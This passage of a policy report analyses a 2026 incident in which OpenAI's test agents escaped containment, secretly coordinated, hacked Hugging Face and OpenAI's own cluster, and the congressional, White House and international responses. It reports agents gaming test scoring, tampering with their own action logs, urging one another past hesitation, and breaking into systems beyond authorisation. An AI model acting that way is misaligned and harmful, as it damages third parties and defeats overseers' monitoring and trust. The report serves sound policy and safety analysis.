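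The survey received its last answers six days before OpenAI disclosed the first of the summer's break-ins by AI models. It is therefore a useful baseline, provided the institute repeats it with the same questions and publishes their exact wording. The institute would learn most by surveying the same 111 people again instead of drawing a new sample, as the 2023 survey of local officials did.

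## Rogue agents, a resignation and the reaction in Congress, July to September 2026

The Institute for Security and Technology closed its survey of security officials on 15 July 2026. The next day Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that an unusually automated attacker had broken into its systems. It had already reported the attack to the police, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the attacker was a group of its own AI agents, which had got out of a test environment. By mid-September, dozens of members of Congress were promoting plans to regulate AI.

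### How the agents got to Hugging Face

OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could attack software, and had reduced their safeguards so that refusals would not hide what they could do. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each intended to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another. About 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

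Many of the agents had impossible tasks, which the designers of the test had included by mistake. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the attack.

The agents looked for ways to cheat and soon worked out the test answers. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring software to check how they had found the answers, so they kept going. The software did not check this, and the attack could not have raised their scores. OpenAI first described the attack as an attempt to steal test solutions, but METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

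OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July a repair happened to wipe the agents' messages, but the people leading it didn't know what the messages meant, and OpenAI restarted the tests.

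The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and the company's own monitoring detected them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. On 19 July, OpenAI received the alert that led it to the agents. By then they were also inside OpenAI's network, where they gained full control of a research cluster. The next day, OpenAI connected them to the Hugging Face attack.

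Two other developers made similar disclosures that summer. Anthropic reported that its models had reached the internet from test environments belonging to outside companies and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. According to MeriTalk, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company after a badly configured test gave it internet access. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some tests while they added safeguards.

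### What the incident showed

The agents took unauthorised action against a real company, and some of them recognised this in their reasoning. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" but carried on towards its goal. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a third agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

The agents also coordinated without being told to. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. At most about 6% of the agents OpenAI launched exchanged messages, but more than half of those that did joined the attack. Most of the other agents may never have found the messages, so their absence doesn't show that they would have refused.

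The agents collected passwords and access to other computers in order to pass a test. Neither OpenAI nor METR reported agents that sought power for its own sake. Stuart Russell had told senators in 2023 that a machine with a badly chosen objective would behave in much this way. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood Research, writes in a summary that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They did try to tamper with records of their own actions, mostly to fool the scoring software.

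The incident was not self-improvement either, because the agents did not design or train a new model. However, OpenAI found that this kind of cheating and unauthorised messages both became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the agents' model, and that the training had rewarded some of the cheating.

Observers told Booth that this was the first real case of loss of control. OpenAI had not fully lost control, because it could still stop the agents once it knew about them. But it took eight days from the break-in to notice what they were doing, and its ability to stop them was of little use until then.

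METR's investigation is much better evidence than OpenAI's word alone, since the investigators read agents' unedited reasoning and took no payment. But OpenAI set the scope, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the investigation covered only the days around the attack. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or response, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. They had little time to read over a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI tools, which they described as often unreliable. They also admitted worrying that a report could discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, though they stood by their conclusions.

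### A bad test or a warning

Many security specialists blamed OpenAI. Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026), a Hungarian report, collects the views of four of them. One, Martin Boone, thought an isolated test should have had no internet connection at all. Another, Dan Guido, pointed out that the containment had failed while the models' safeguards were off.

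In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) makes the engineering case in more detail. OpenAI had isolated the agents from one another but let all of them use a shared service connected to the network. Designers of web browsers assume that hostile code will eventually escape its container, so they add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage. OpenAI was testing models that specialise in finding security flaws, and should have assumed the same.

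The test is also part of the deflationary explanation. OpenAI gave very persistent agents impossible tasks and no good way to give up. If OpenAI had removed the 198 unsolved tasks, most of the conversations that led to the attack might never have started. On this view, the agents behaved as anyone should have expected, and the remedy is competent engineering.

Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026), a conservative commentary on an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, goes further and accuses engineers of watching the model exploit weaknesses and letting it continue so they could see what it could do. Staff did let a test continue on 27 June, but that was two weeks before the break-in, and OpenAI's timeline gives no sign that anyone there was watching the attack itself.

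John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the affair "primarily a public-relations story" in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*. He argued that since 2019 OpenAI had advertised its products' power by warning about their dangers. OpenAI did describe the attack flatteringly, as "state-of-the-art". But Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in before anyone knew OpenAI was responsible, and METR later confirmed much of what happened from the agents' own transcripts. In October, Higgins (2026) still complained in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that commentators had accepted the industry's version too readily.

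Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the most alarming interpretation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also thought it was a mistake to blame one company, because milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

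Amodei presented this as a worry, not a measurement. It depends on abilities improving quickly while developers fail to correct the agents' behaviour or contain them better. After July, OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers had strong reasons to do both. But OpenAI expected many other models, including ones anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. The people using those models may take fewer precautions than OpenAI will after such an embarrassment.

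The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Weak containment explains how the agents could attack Hugging Face, but not why they tried. Impossible tasks explain much of the motive, but customers will also give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible, and will expect them to report failure instead of breaking into another company. The incident is strong evidence that developers need better tests, monitoring and training, but weaker evidence for Amodei's timetable.

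### The employees' letter

A week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

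The letter's signers were asking for the means to slow down later, which many people who reacted to it missed. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a supportive commentary by thezvi, argues that the modest request let people sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether it was time to act. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the wording was too soft and complained that a phrase such as "emerging risks" could mean today's security failures or the end of humanity.

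By 30 July more than 1,200 people had signed the letter. An earlier count, which thezvi reprints, compared signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn. In that count, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Senior researchers signed at higher rates. The letter is good evidence that many influential insiders expected AI research to speed up, but it doesn't show what most employees thought.

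OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters at the Capitol that his company had helped with its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The dilemma is that no company would lose its place if they all slowed down, but one that slowed down alone could lose customers and investors to the others. This is a real reason to want a government involved, though it also gives companies a convenient reason to carry on until that happens.

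### A resignation and an essay

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

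The next day he told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He gave up money by resigning, which is a reason to take his concerns seriously, though he had worked there for only four months and still owned shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but he worried that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners later.

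Some of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". These statements made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a lone malcontent, but they added expert opinion rather than new test results.

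Amodei published his essay four days after the resignation. The Hugging Face attack was one of two reasons he gave for slowing down. The other was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. He called this recursive self-improvement and said it was "starting to happen". He used the term more loosely than Anthropic had in June, when it meant a closed loop without people.

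He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then try to include authoritarian states. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time. He argued that by 2026 researchers could make good use of an extra year or two.

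Anthropic committed only to the first step, under which outsiders would watch its work but it would not have to slow down. Altman promised to do the same. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed in the right direction but that details remained to be settled, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the full plan.

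Altman also announced that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until 2027 over safety concerns. This was a bigger sacrifice than agreeing with a rival, although a company can have several reasons to postpone a share sale. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubted that the industry should police itself at all. He noted that Anthropic was preparing its own share sale and winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow.

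### What lawmakers proposed

Two House bills appeared on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Their sponsors had probably started work on them earlier, since two days leaves little time to draft a bill. Senator Mark Warner saw the incident as support for a position he already held. Before the announcement, he had proposed compulsory testing of powerful models by the National Security Agency, and afterwards he said that the incident was "precisely why" the country needed it, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

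WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* sets out the main bills under discussion by mid-September:

| Bill | Main sponsors | First public | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | 23 July | Make developers able to shut down advanced systems, and let the government order it |
| Frontier Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | 23 July | Require independent audits, and let the government suspend development if catastrophe is imminent |
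| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | 3 September | Ban superintelligence, and pause advanced development until a new agency sets rules |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Mike Lawler (Republican) | 9 September | Have a standards agency develop ways to identify, monitor and control agents |
| Unpublished Senate bill | Amy Klobuchar (Democrat), Ted Cruz and John Thune (Republicans) | about 10 September | Require companies to test for and report catastrophic risks |

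The bills would have helped to different degrees in July. OpenAI could shut its agents down, so a kill switch would have made little difference until somebody noticed the attack. Better monitoring, which Gottheimer and Lawler wanted, might have caught it sooner. An auditor under the Frontier Act might have found the shared service or asked what became of the alert on 27 June.

Lieu and Moran's bill uses the phrase "loss-of-control scenario" for any risky action a model takes that its developer did not intend. That includes the Hugging Face attack, but it is broader than people being unable to stop a system. A legislator using the bill's meaning could therefore correctly say that loss of control had already happened, while a colleague using the narrower meaning could correctly deny it.

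The Senate bill was aimed at nuclear and biological threats that AI makes easier, whereas Coxon had warned about companies losing control of self-improving AI. People close to the negotiations told Semafor that his resignation was a large part of the motivation for the bill, according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. But Thune and Klobuchar were reviving a bill from 2023. Tests for one danger don't necessarily detect the other, although a single law could require tests for both.

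### The superintelligence ban

Sanders and Casar had announced their ban five days before Coxon resigned, so his resignation can't have prompted it. Sanders's office justified the bill with the summer's incidents. These are good evidence for the part of the bill that, according to Sanders and Casar, would have a new agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and resisting shutdown. They are much weaker evidence on whether superintelligence is near or whether a permanent ban is the right response to it.

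Current employees of AI companies had already endorsed the bill when its sponsors unveiled it on 23 September. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thought the most likely outcome of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Associated Press reported that the bill had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress. Sanders told reporters that he would rather be accused of alarmism than be asleep at the wheel.

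The bill had not become law by early December. Casar had called it a top priority for Democrats if they won both houses of Congress, which they did in November. That month, Reason reported that he was now describing a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. A narrower bill could be easier to pass, but it would still have to define recursive self-improvement.

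### Haste, China and the companies' motives

The Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, argued on 13 September that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". According to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, he said lawmakers should not panic and should treat AI as they had treated earlier technologies. He wanted members to meet the heads of the AI companies first.

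Johnson had a good case against haste, because the House had only four legislative days left before members went home to campaign, too few to settle a definition of superintelligence. His point about China is strongest against a moratorium, which would stop American companies while Chinese ones continued. It is weaker against audits or better monitoring, which would slow American companies much less and might protect their models from theft. Johnson also said he wanted to make sure the models were safe, so he wasn't denying that there was a danger.

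Republicans were divided. Anna Paulina Luna of Florida called for the special session that Johnson opposed. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI, called its conduct "reckless" and sent it 16 questions about the attack. Thune, the majority leader, was helping to write the Senate bill while President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

Democrats agreed that Congress should act but disagreed on how. Sanders and his allies wanted a ban and a pause, while others preferred safety reviews or compulsory reporting. Ro Khanna called for an agency like those that regulate aviation and nuclear power. Barack Obama urged the party to put AI at the centre of its agenda, and Hillary Clinton wanted a commission working at "warp speed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*. Some Democrats were planning a special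 House committee on AI, but LaCasse noted that colleagues on the committees already responsible for AI might resist losing influence.

Distrust of the AI companies and their employees crossed party lines. Sanders thought the companies' promises to slow down were empty. Cruz questioned on social media whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that support liberal causes, according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Coxon said the decision was his own. Cruz had also called the risk "scary as hell" and was working on the Senate bill, so he seems to have taken the warning seriously while distrusting Coxon. He may have wanted to respond to public alarm without giving Democrats a campaign issue.

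David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, made the sharpest attack on the companies. He wrote that they could slow down without anyone's permission, and accused them of wanting an exemption from competition law to form a cartel. He added that they feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Amodei had admitted that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. Sacks's suspicion was reasonable, since an agreement to slow down could also keep out new competitors, but a selfish motive for slowing down would not reduce the danger.

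### Why a resignation moved Congress

Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, told the Wall Street Journal that this was the first time most politicians had "actually heard from a researcher". But Bengio, Russell and Amodei had testified to the Senate in 2023, and Hinton had left Google that year to speak freely. Silverman may be right about most members, since few sit on the committees that heard such testimony.

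The resignation also caused less of the activity than the headlines suggested. Two of the five bills dated from July, and the superintelligence ban was announced before Coxon's post. House Democrats had discussed a special committee with their leader the week before. On 4 September the legislators who wrote three state AI laws had called the summer's incidents "a warning shot to us all" in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Gottheimer and Lawler presented their bill the day after Coxon resigned, but they cited the Hugging Face attack.

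Still, within a day or so of the resignation, Luna called for a special session, Khanna called for a new agency, and Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal sent letters to OpenAI. This change has several plausible causes.

One possible explanation is the incident itself. Coxon's warning was easier to believe after agents had attacked a real company, and OpenAI and METR had published their detailed accounts only 13 days earlier. Hawley and Blumenthal both asked about the attack. But if the incident alone had been enough, the rush should have come in late July or August. Congress's summer recess may explain part of the delay.

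Coxon's resignation does not by itself explain the reaction, because other insiders had resigned with much less effect. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that the world was in peril. Coxon's lost shares cannot explain the first reactions either, because he only disclosed the loss on 9 September, when many lawmakers were already announcing their proposals.

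Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and about 1 million for Sharma's, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Views don't show how many people read a post or believed it. Lichtenberg also describes an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. False claims can spread this way just as easily as true ones, so a senator can't judge from the size of the audience whether Coxon was right.

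The election was eight weeks away. Bill Foster, a Democrat who wanted the special committee, said AI was often the first thing voters raised with him. Many of them were angry about data centres, and Lichtenberg cites polls in which at least 71% opposed having one nearby. A candidate could address worries about both electricity bills and human extinction by promising to be tough on AI companies.

Members may also have followed one another, as the legislators Zelizer studied and ControlAI's British supporters seem to have done. A Republican who privately worried about AI risked less by speaking after Cruz had called it scary. Amodei's essay and his rivals' support may have kept the reaction going, but they came too late to have started it.

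These causes can't be separated on the existing record, because nearly all of them were present in September. When Leike and Sharma resigned, there had been no recent attack by AI agents, their audiences were far smaller than Coxon's, and the next election was at least five months away. Any of those differences could explain why Congress largely ignored them. The causes also affected one another, since the attack probably helped Coxon find his audience, and that audience gave candidates a reason to respond.

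It is also unclear how many members changed their beliefs, because nobody is known to have asked the same members about AI before and after the resignation. Writing a letter or calling for a special session is easy for a politician, and the House was about to leave Washington, so most members could demand action without having to vote on it. A researcher could compare members' statements from late July and August with those after 8 September, and check whether members in close races changed more than those in safe seats. That would help measure the effect of the election, but every member had heard about the attack and the resignation by then, so there would be no comparison group for either.

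## The White House and other governments, August to December 2026

Few members of Congress talked about AI often enough in 2026 for anyone to trace how their views changed, but President Trump did. He was both alarmed by AI and keen to win a race for it long before that summer's incidents. In June 2024, as a candidate, he told the YouTuber Logan Paul that AI was a "superpower" with "alarming" abilities, according to TIME's *Trump Worries AI Deepfakes Could Trigger Nuclear War*. He worried that a faked video of a president announcing a missile launch could provoke a real launch. He said he had asked Elon Musk whether a rival leader could tell the video was fake, and that Musk had said no. He also said, "We have to take the lead over China."

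### The model review of August

Trump's June executive order invited developers to let federal agencies examine their strongest models for up to 30 days before release. Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026) describes this as a compromise, since an earlier draft had allowed 90 days and technology companies wanted 14. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the order rules out compulsory licences. The order also directs the National Security Agency to set a classified benchmark to determine which models qualify for review.

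The administration finished the detailed framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but did not publish it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump on 9 September to release it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still secret the next day.

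The government has good reason to hide the benchmark, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. That doesn't justify hiding the rest of the framework. Without seeing the rest, a member of Congress could not tell what the reviewers were looking for. The order was a response to Anthropic's Mythos model, so the reviewers were probably looking mainly for hacking ability. Such a review would not show whether a model might do something its developer never intended.

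### "The whole thing is a hoax"

On 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump wrote on social media that AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX". He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Later that day he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Huang put the call on speaker, and Trump told the audience, "The robots will not be taking over."

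Trump's dismissal of AI concerns was less complete than the headlines suggested. ITPro's *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call* reports that he also said in the call that "we have to be careful" and do things "prudently", though this didn't mean stopping an industry. The Los Angeles Times reported that he also wrote that his administration had stopped AI "people" such as Amodei from doing bad or potentially bad things, which suggests he thinks AI companies can do harm.

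Huang regularly advised Trump. In June he had said that Trump "calls me in the middle of the night" (Boak, *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump*, 2026). He understands the technology far better than most presidential advisers, but Nvidia would lose chip sales in a slowdown. Trump also heard the other side from Amodei, who dined with him on 27 September, according to Ya Libnan's *5 takeaways from Trump’s combative Time interview* (2026).

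### The administration's case

Trump's main argument was about China. "If we don't have it, China's gonna have it," he told CBS in November, adding that this would put the US at an "unbelievable disadvantage". A country that restricts its own companies can't be sure that a rival will do the same. Trump had gone further in September, when he wrote that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres. That same day China's spy chief warned that AI could endanger the Communist Party's hold on power, the Los Angeles Times reported. The warning suggests that Beijing had its own reasons to want limits, but it doesn't refute Trump's argument, because a government can fear a technology and still race to build it.

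The economic argument was simpler. Trump told Time magazine on 28 September, "We're making a lot of money with that industry," and in his call to Huang he called data centres "the oil of the next 20, 25 years". Lost growth would harm people too, so this is a fair reason to want rules that cost the economy little, but it is not evidence about the size of the danger.

Vice President JD Vance voiced the administration's suspicion of the companies on 14 September, when he called it a "bit weird" that so many were "begging the government to regulate them" (Financial Express, 2026). David Sacks had accused them of wanting to form a cartel. Large companies can benefit from rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, so a leader should ask who gains from a proposed rule. Leaders should also ask what companies that oppose regulation, including Nvidia, would gain without it.

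Trump also argued that the government already had enough power. Asked what he would do if the leading developers did "bad things", he told Time, "I have a DOJ, I have an FBI." Companies also faced the threat of lawsuits, which Sacks said they feared. That threat gives them a reason to take care before anything happens. The argument that existing powers are enough is the administration's best, because it can be right even if the danger is real.

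But prosecutors usually have to show that a person meant to break the law, and nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face. On 29 September a reporter asked Trump who should be accountable if an AI agent committed a crime. He replied that the technology was now called "S.I.", according to The Daily Beast's *Angry Trump Cuts Off Female Reporter to Go On Crackpot Rant*. When Time asked about OpenAI agents that had meddled with federal websites, he said, "Who breached it? They're not allowed to do that." His answer suggests that he knew little about the incidents.

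In November Trump gave an example of how he thought control should work. He said his officials had told an executive at a large AI company to prepare for jail, and that the executive had then "totally changed everything". He added that he didn't think the conduct had been malicious. International Business Times UK's *Trump Recounts Asking an AI Executive if He Liked Orange* notes that he gave no name, date or allegation, and that nobody has corroborated the story. Even if it is true, such a threat works only when officials know about the problem, and OpenAI itself had been slow to notice the attack on Hugging Face.

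### The accord of 29 September

The day after the Time interview, nearly 20 technology leaders had lunch at the White House. The heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed a one-page accord with Trump. Others at the lunch, including the heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD, did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

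The signatories promised four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring worked, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole system. The monitoring covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. It must also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, Trump had signed an accord covering the behaviour that had alarmed Congress.

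Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it sets no common test and names no common auditor. Two companies could therefore both pass their audits after very different checks. An official who was there told Time that the White House and the industry left with an understanding of "no surprises if something happens". That would help the White House prepare a response, but it wouldn't prevent an incident.

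The accord says "it may make sense" to turn its steps into law later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said that, thanks to Trump, the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Both could agree to the same text because it left open whether a law should follow.

### Hours with a chatbot

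Time's article, published on 1 October, also described a private meeting between Trump and Musk in the Oval Office in December 2025. Trump spent hours asking Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, about his presidency and legacy. He also asked how Venezuelans would react if the US captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an unnamed official who was present, Grok replied that Maduro was repressive and deeply unpopular, and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate.

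Trump ordered Maduro's capture the next month, and people did celebrate in the streets. Unnamed officials told Time that Trump "came away thinking Grok was ingenious" (reprinted in Goddard, *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots*, 2026). Time's article included no response from the White House, Musk or xAI about the exchange, according to Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026).

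If the officials are right, Trump formed a high opinion of AI from one correct prediction. The prediction was easy, since Maduro was well known to be unpopular and some people celebrate the fall of almost any disliked ruler. A fair test would have included questions with less obvious answers and a record of how often Grok got them wrong. Trump also saw the chatbot under favorable conditions, with its owner in the room, and could not have learned from the session how an agent behaves when it has access to other people's computers.

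Some retellings claim more than Time did. The Daily Beast's *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump, 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked* implies in its headline that the chatbot persuaded Trump to act, but Time didn't report that the answer determined any decision. A Ukrainian summary, Channel 24's *Трамп радився з нейромережею Grok перед арештом Мадуро та назвав її геніальною*, states that the conversation inspired him to give American developers a free hand. But he revoked Joe Biden's order on AI safety testing and announced a huge data centre venture with OpenAI in January 2025, eleven months before he talked to Grok, so the conversation may have strengthened his enthusiasm but can't have started it.

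### Polls and a lost election

In early September aides showed Trump surveys by his own pollster, Tony Fabrizio, that found widespread fear of lost jobs, rising costs and AI escaping human control. One aide told Time that Trump "really just didn't seem to care". He made his "hoax" remarks shortly afterwards, so at first the surveys had no visible effect on what he said.

Independent polls that month had similar results. In a University of Massachusetts poll, 23% of Americans approved of Trump's handling of AI and 57% disapproved. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast. A University of Maryland study was more awkward for Republican politicians, because 79% of Republicans, along with 85% of Democrats, wanted a government agency to regulate and monitor AI. Leaders can't learn from these polls whether AI is dangerous, but they can see that opposing all regulation could lose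 votes.

The Republicans lost both houses of Congress on 3 November. AI was probably a small part of the reason. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Trump blamed weak candidates, the war with Iran, petrol prices and dislike of Israel, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026).

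In the same interview, Trump spoke more mildly about AI than he had in September. He said "the risk is not nearly as real as they talk" and could be managed. He also said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not put the US in second place. Asked whether he would work with Democrats on AI safety, he said "Absolutely", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump reveals he threatened to jail AI Executive over security concerns*.

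From January, Democrats will be able to hold hearings, issue subpoenas and bring AI bills to a vote. CityNews reported that their leading ideas include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reporting, but that they have not agreed on a bill or on whether federal rules should override state laws. Trump can also veto any bill they pass.

### The task force

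On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. A week earlier Trump had told Time that it would consist of industry leaders advising him, but its four named members were all senior officials. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, nothing published at the time gave the group a role in enforcing the accord.

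NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reported that the task force agreed at its first meeting, on 15 October, to address cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". It also planned a system for AI developers to warn the government early about breaches, but did not discuss new laws. The task force reported to the president, who had called the fear of losing control a hoax a month before it agreed to study the subject.

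The task force asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to assess the risks. Sacks co-chairs that council, and Huang is a member. They may produce a good report, but both had already publicly taken sides, and Huang has a large financial stake. One way to judge the report is to check whether it relies on evidence from people outside the industry.

On 12 November the task force met to discuss cyberattacks by AI agents. It considered how to encourage banks, energy firms and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal trouble. Emil Michael, its vice chair, reported progress on national standards for developers to disclose safety incidents. The administration did not announce any mandatory reporting, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. Voluntary reports would still give officials more information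 than they had, but companies with the most embarrassing incidents would have the strongest reason not to report them.

### What other leaders promised

In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website for Medicare statistics in June, after the site had refused it information. His government opened an investigation. "We can't ignore AI or prevent it," he told the United Nations, where Australia joined other countries in calling for action to shape AI's development. Albanese took the danger more seriously in public than Trump did but, like Trump, did not announce a binding rule.

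Trump's dealings with China are harder to interpret. After he met President Xi Jinping in September, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Around the start of October, Trump said he did not intend to cooperate with Xi on developing AI, according to a paraphrase in Finance.ua's *Білий дім створив робочу групу для вивчення ризиків та можливостей ШІ*. When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed.

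These statements can all be true, because rivals can refuse to share technology and still agree on limits, as the US and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. But Trump gave no details of the guardrails. In its account, China said only that the countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no mention of this agreement in any written statement from the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). Without a written record, neither side could easily show that the other had broken it.

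On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris Call and Trump's accord. Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, and Google and Meta signed only the accord. The US and China, the governments with the most influence over frontier models, did not sign the Paris Call.

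Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He went further than the others by setting a deadline, but he cannot enforce it.

### The companies' announcements of 30 November

AI companies proposed their own measures before governments had settled on any. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the release of new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved, and it would wait 14 days before using each new model in its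 research on AI capabilities.

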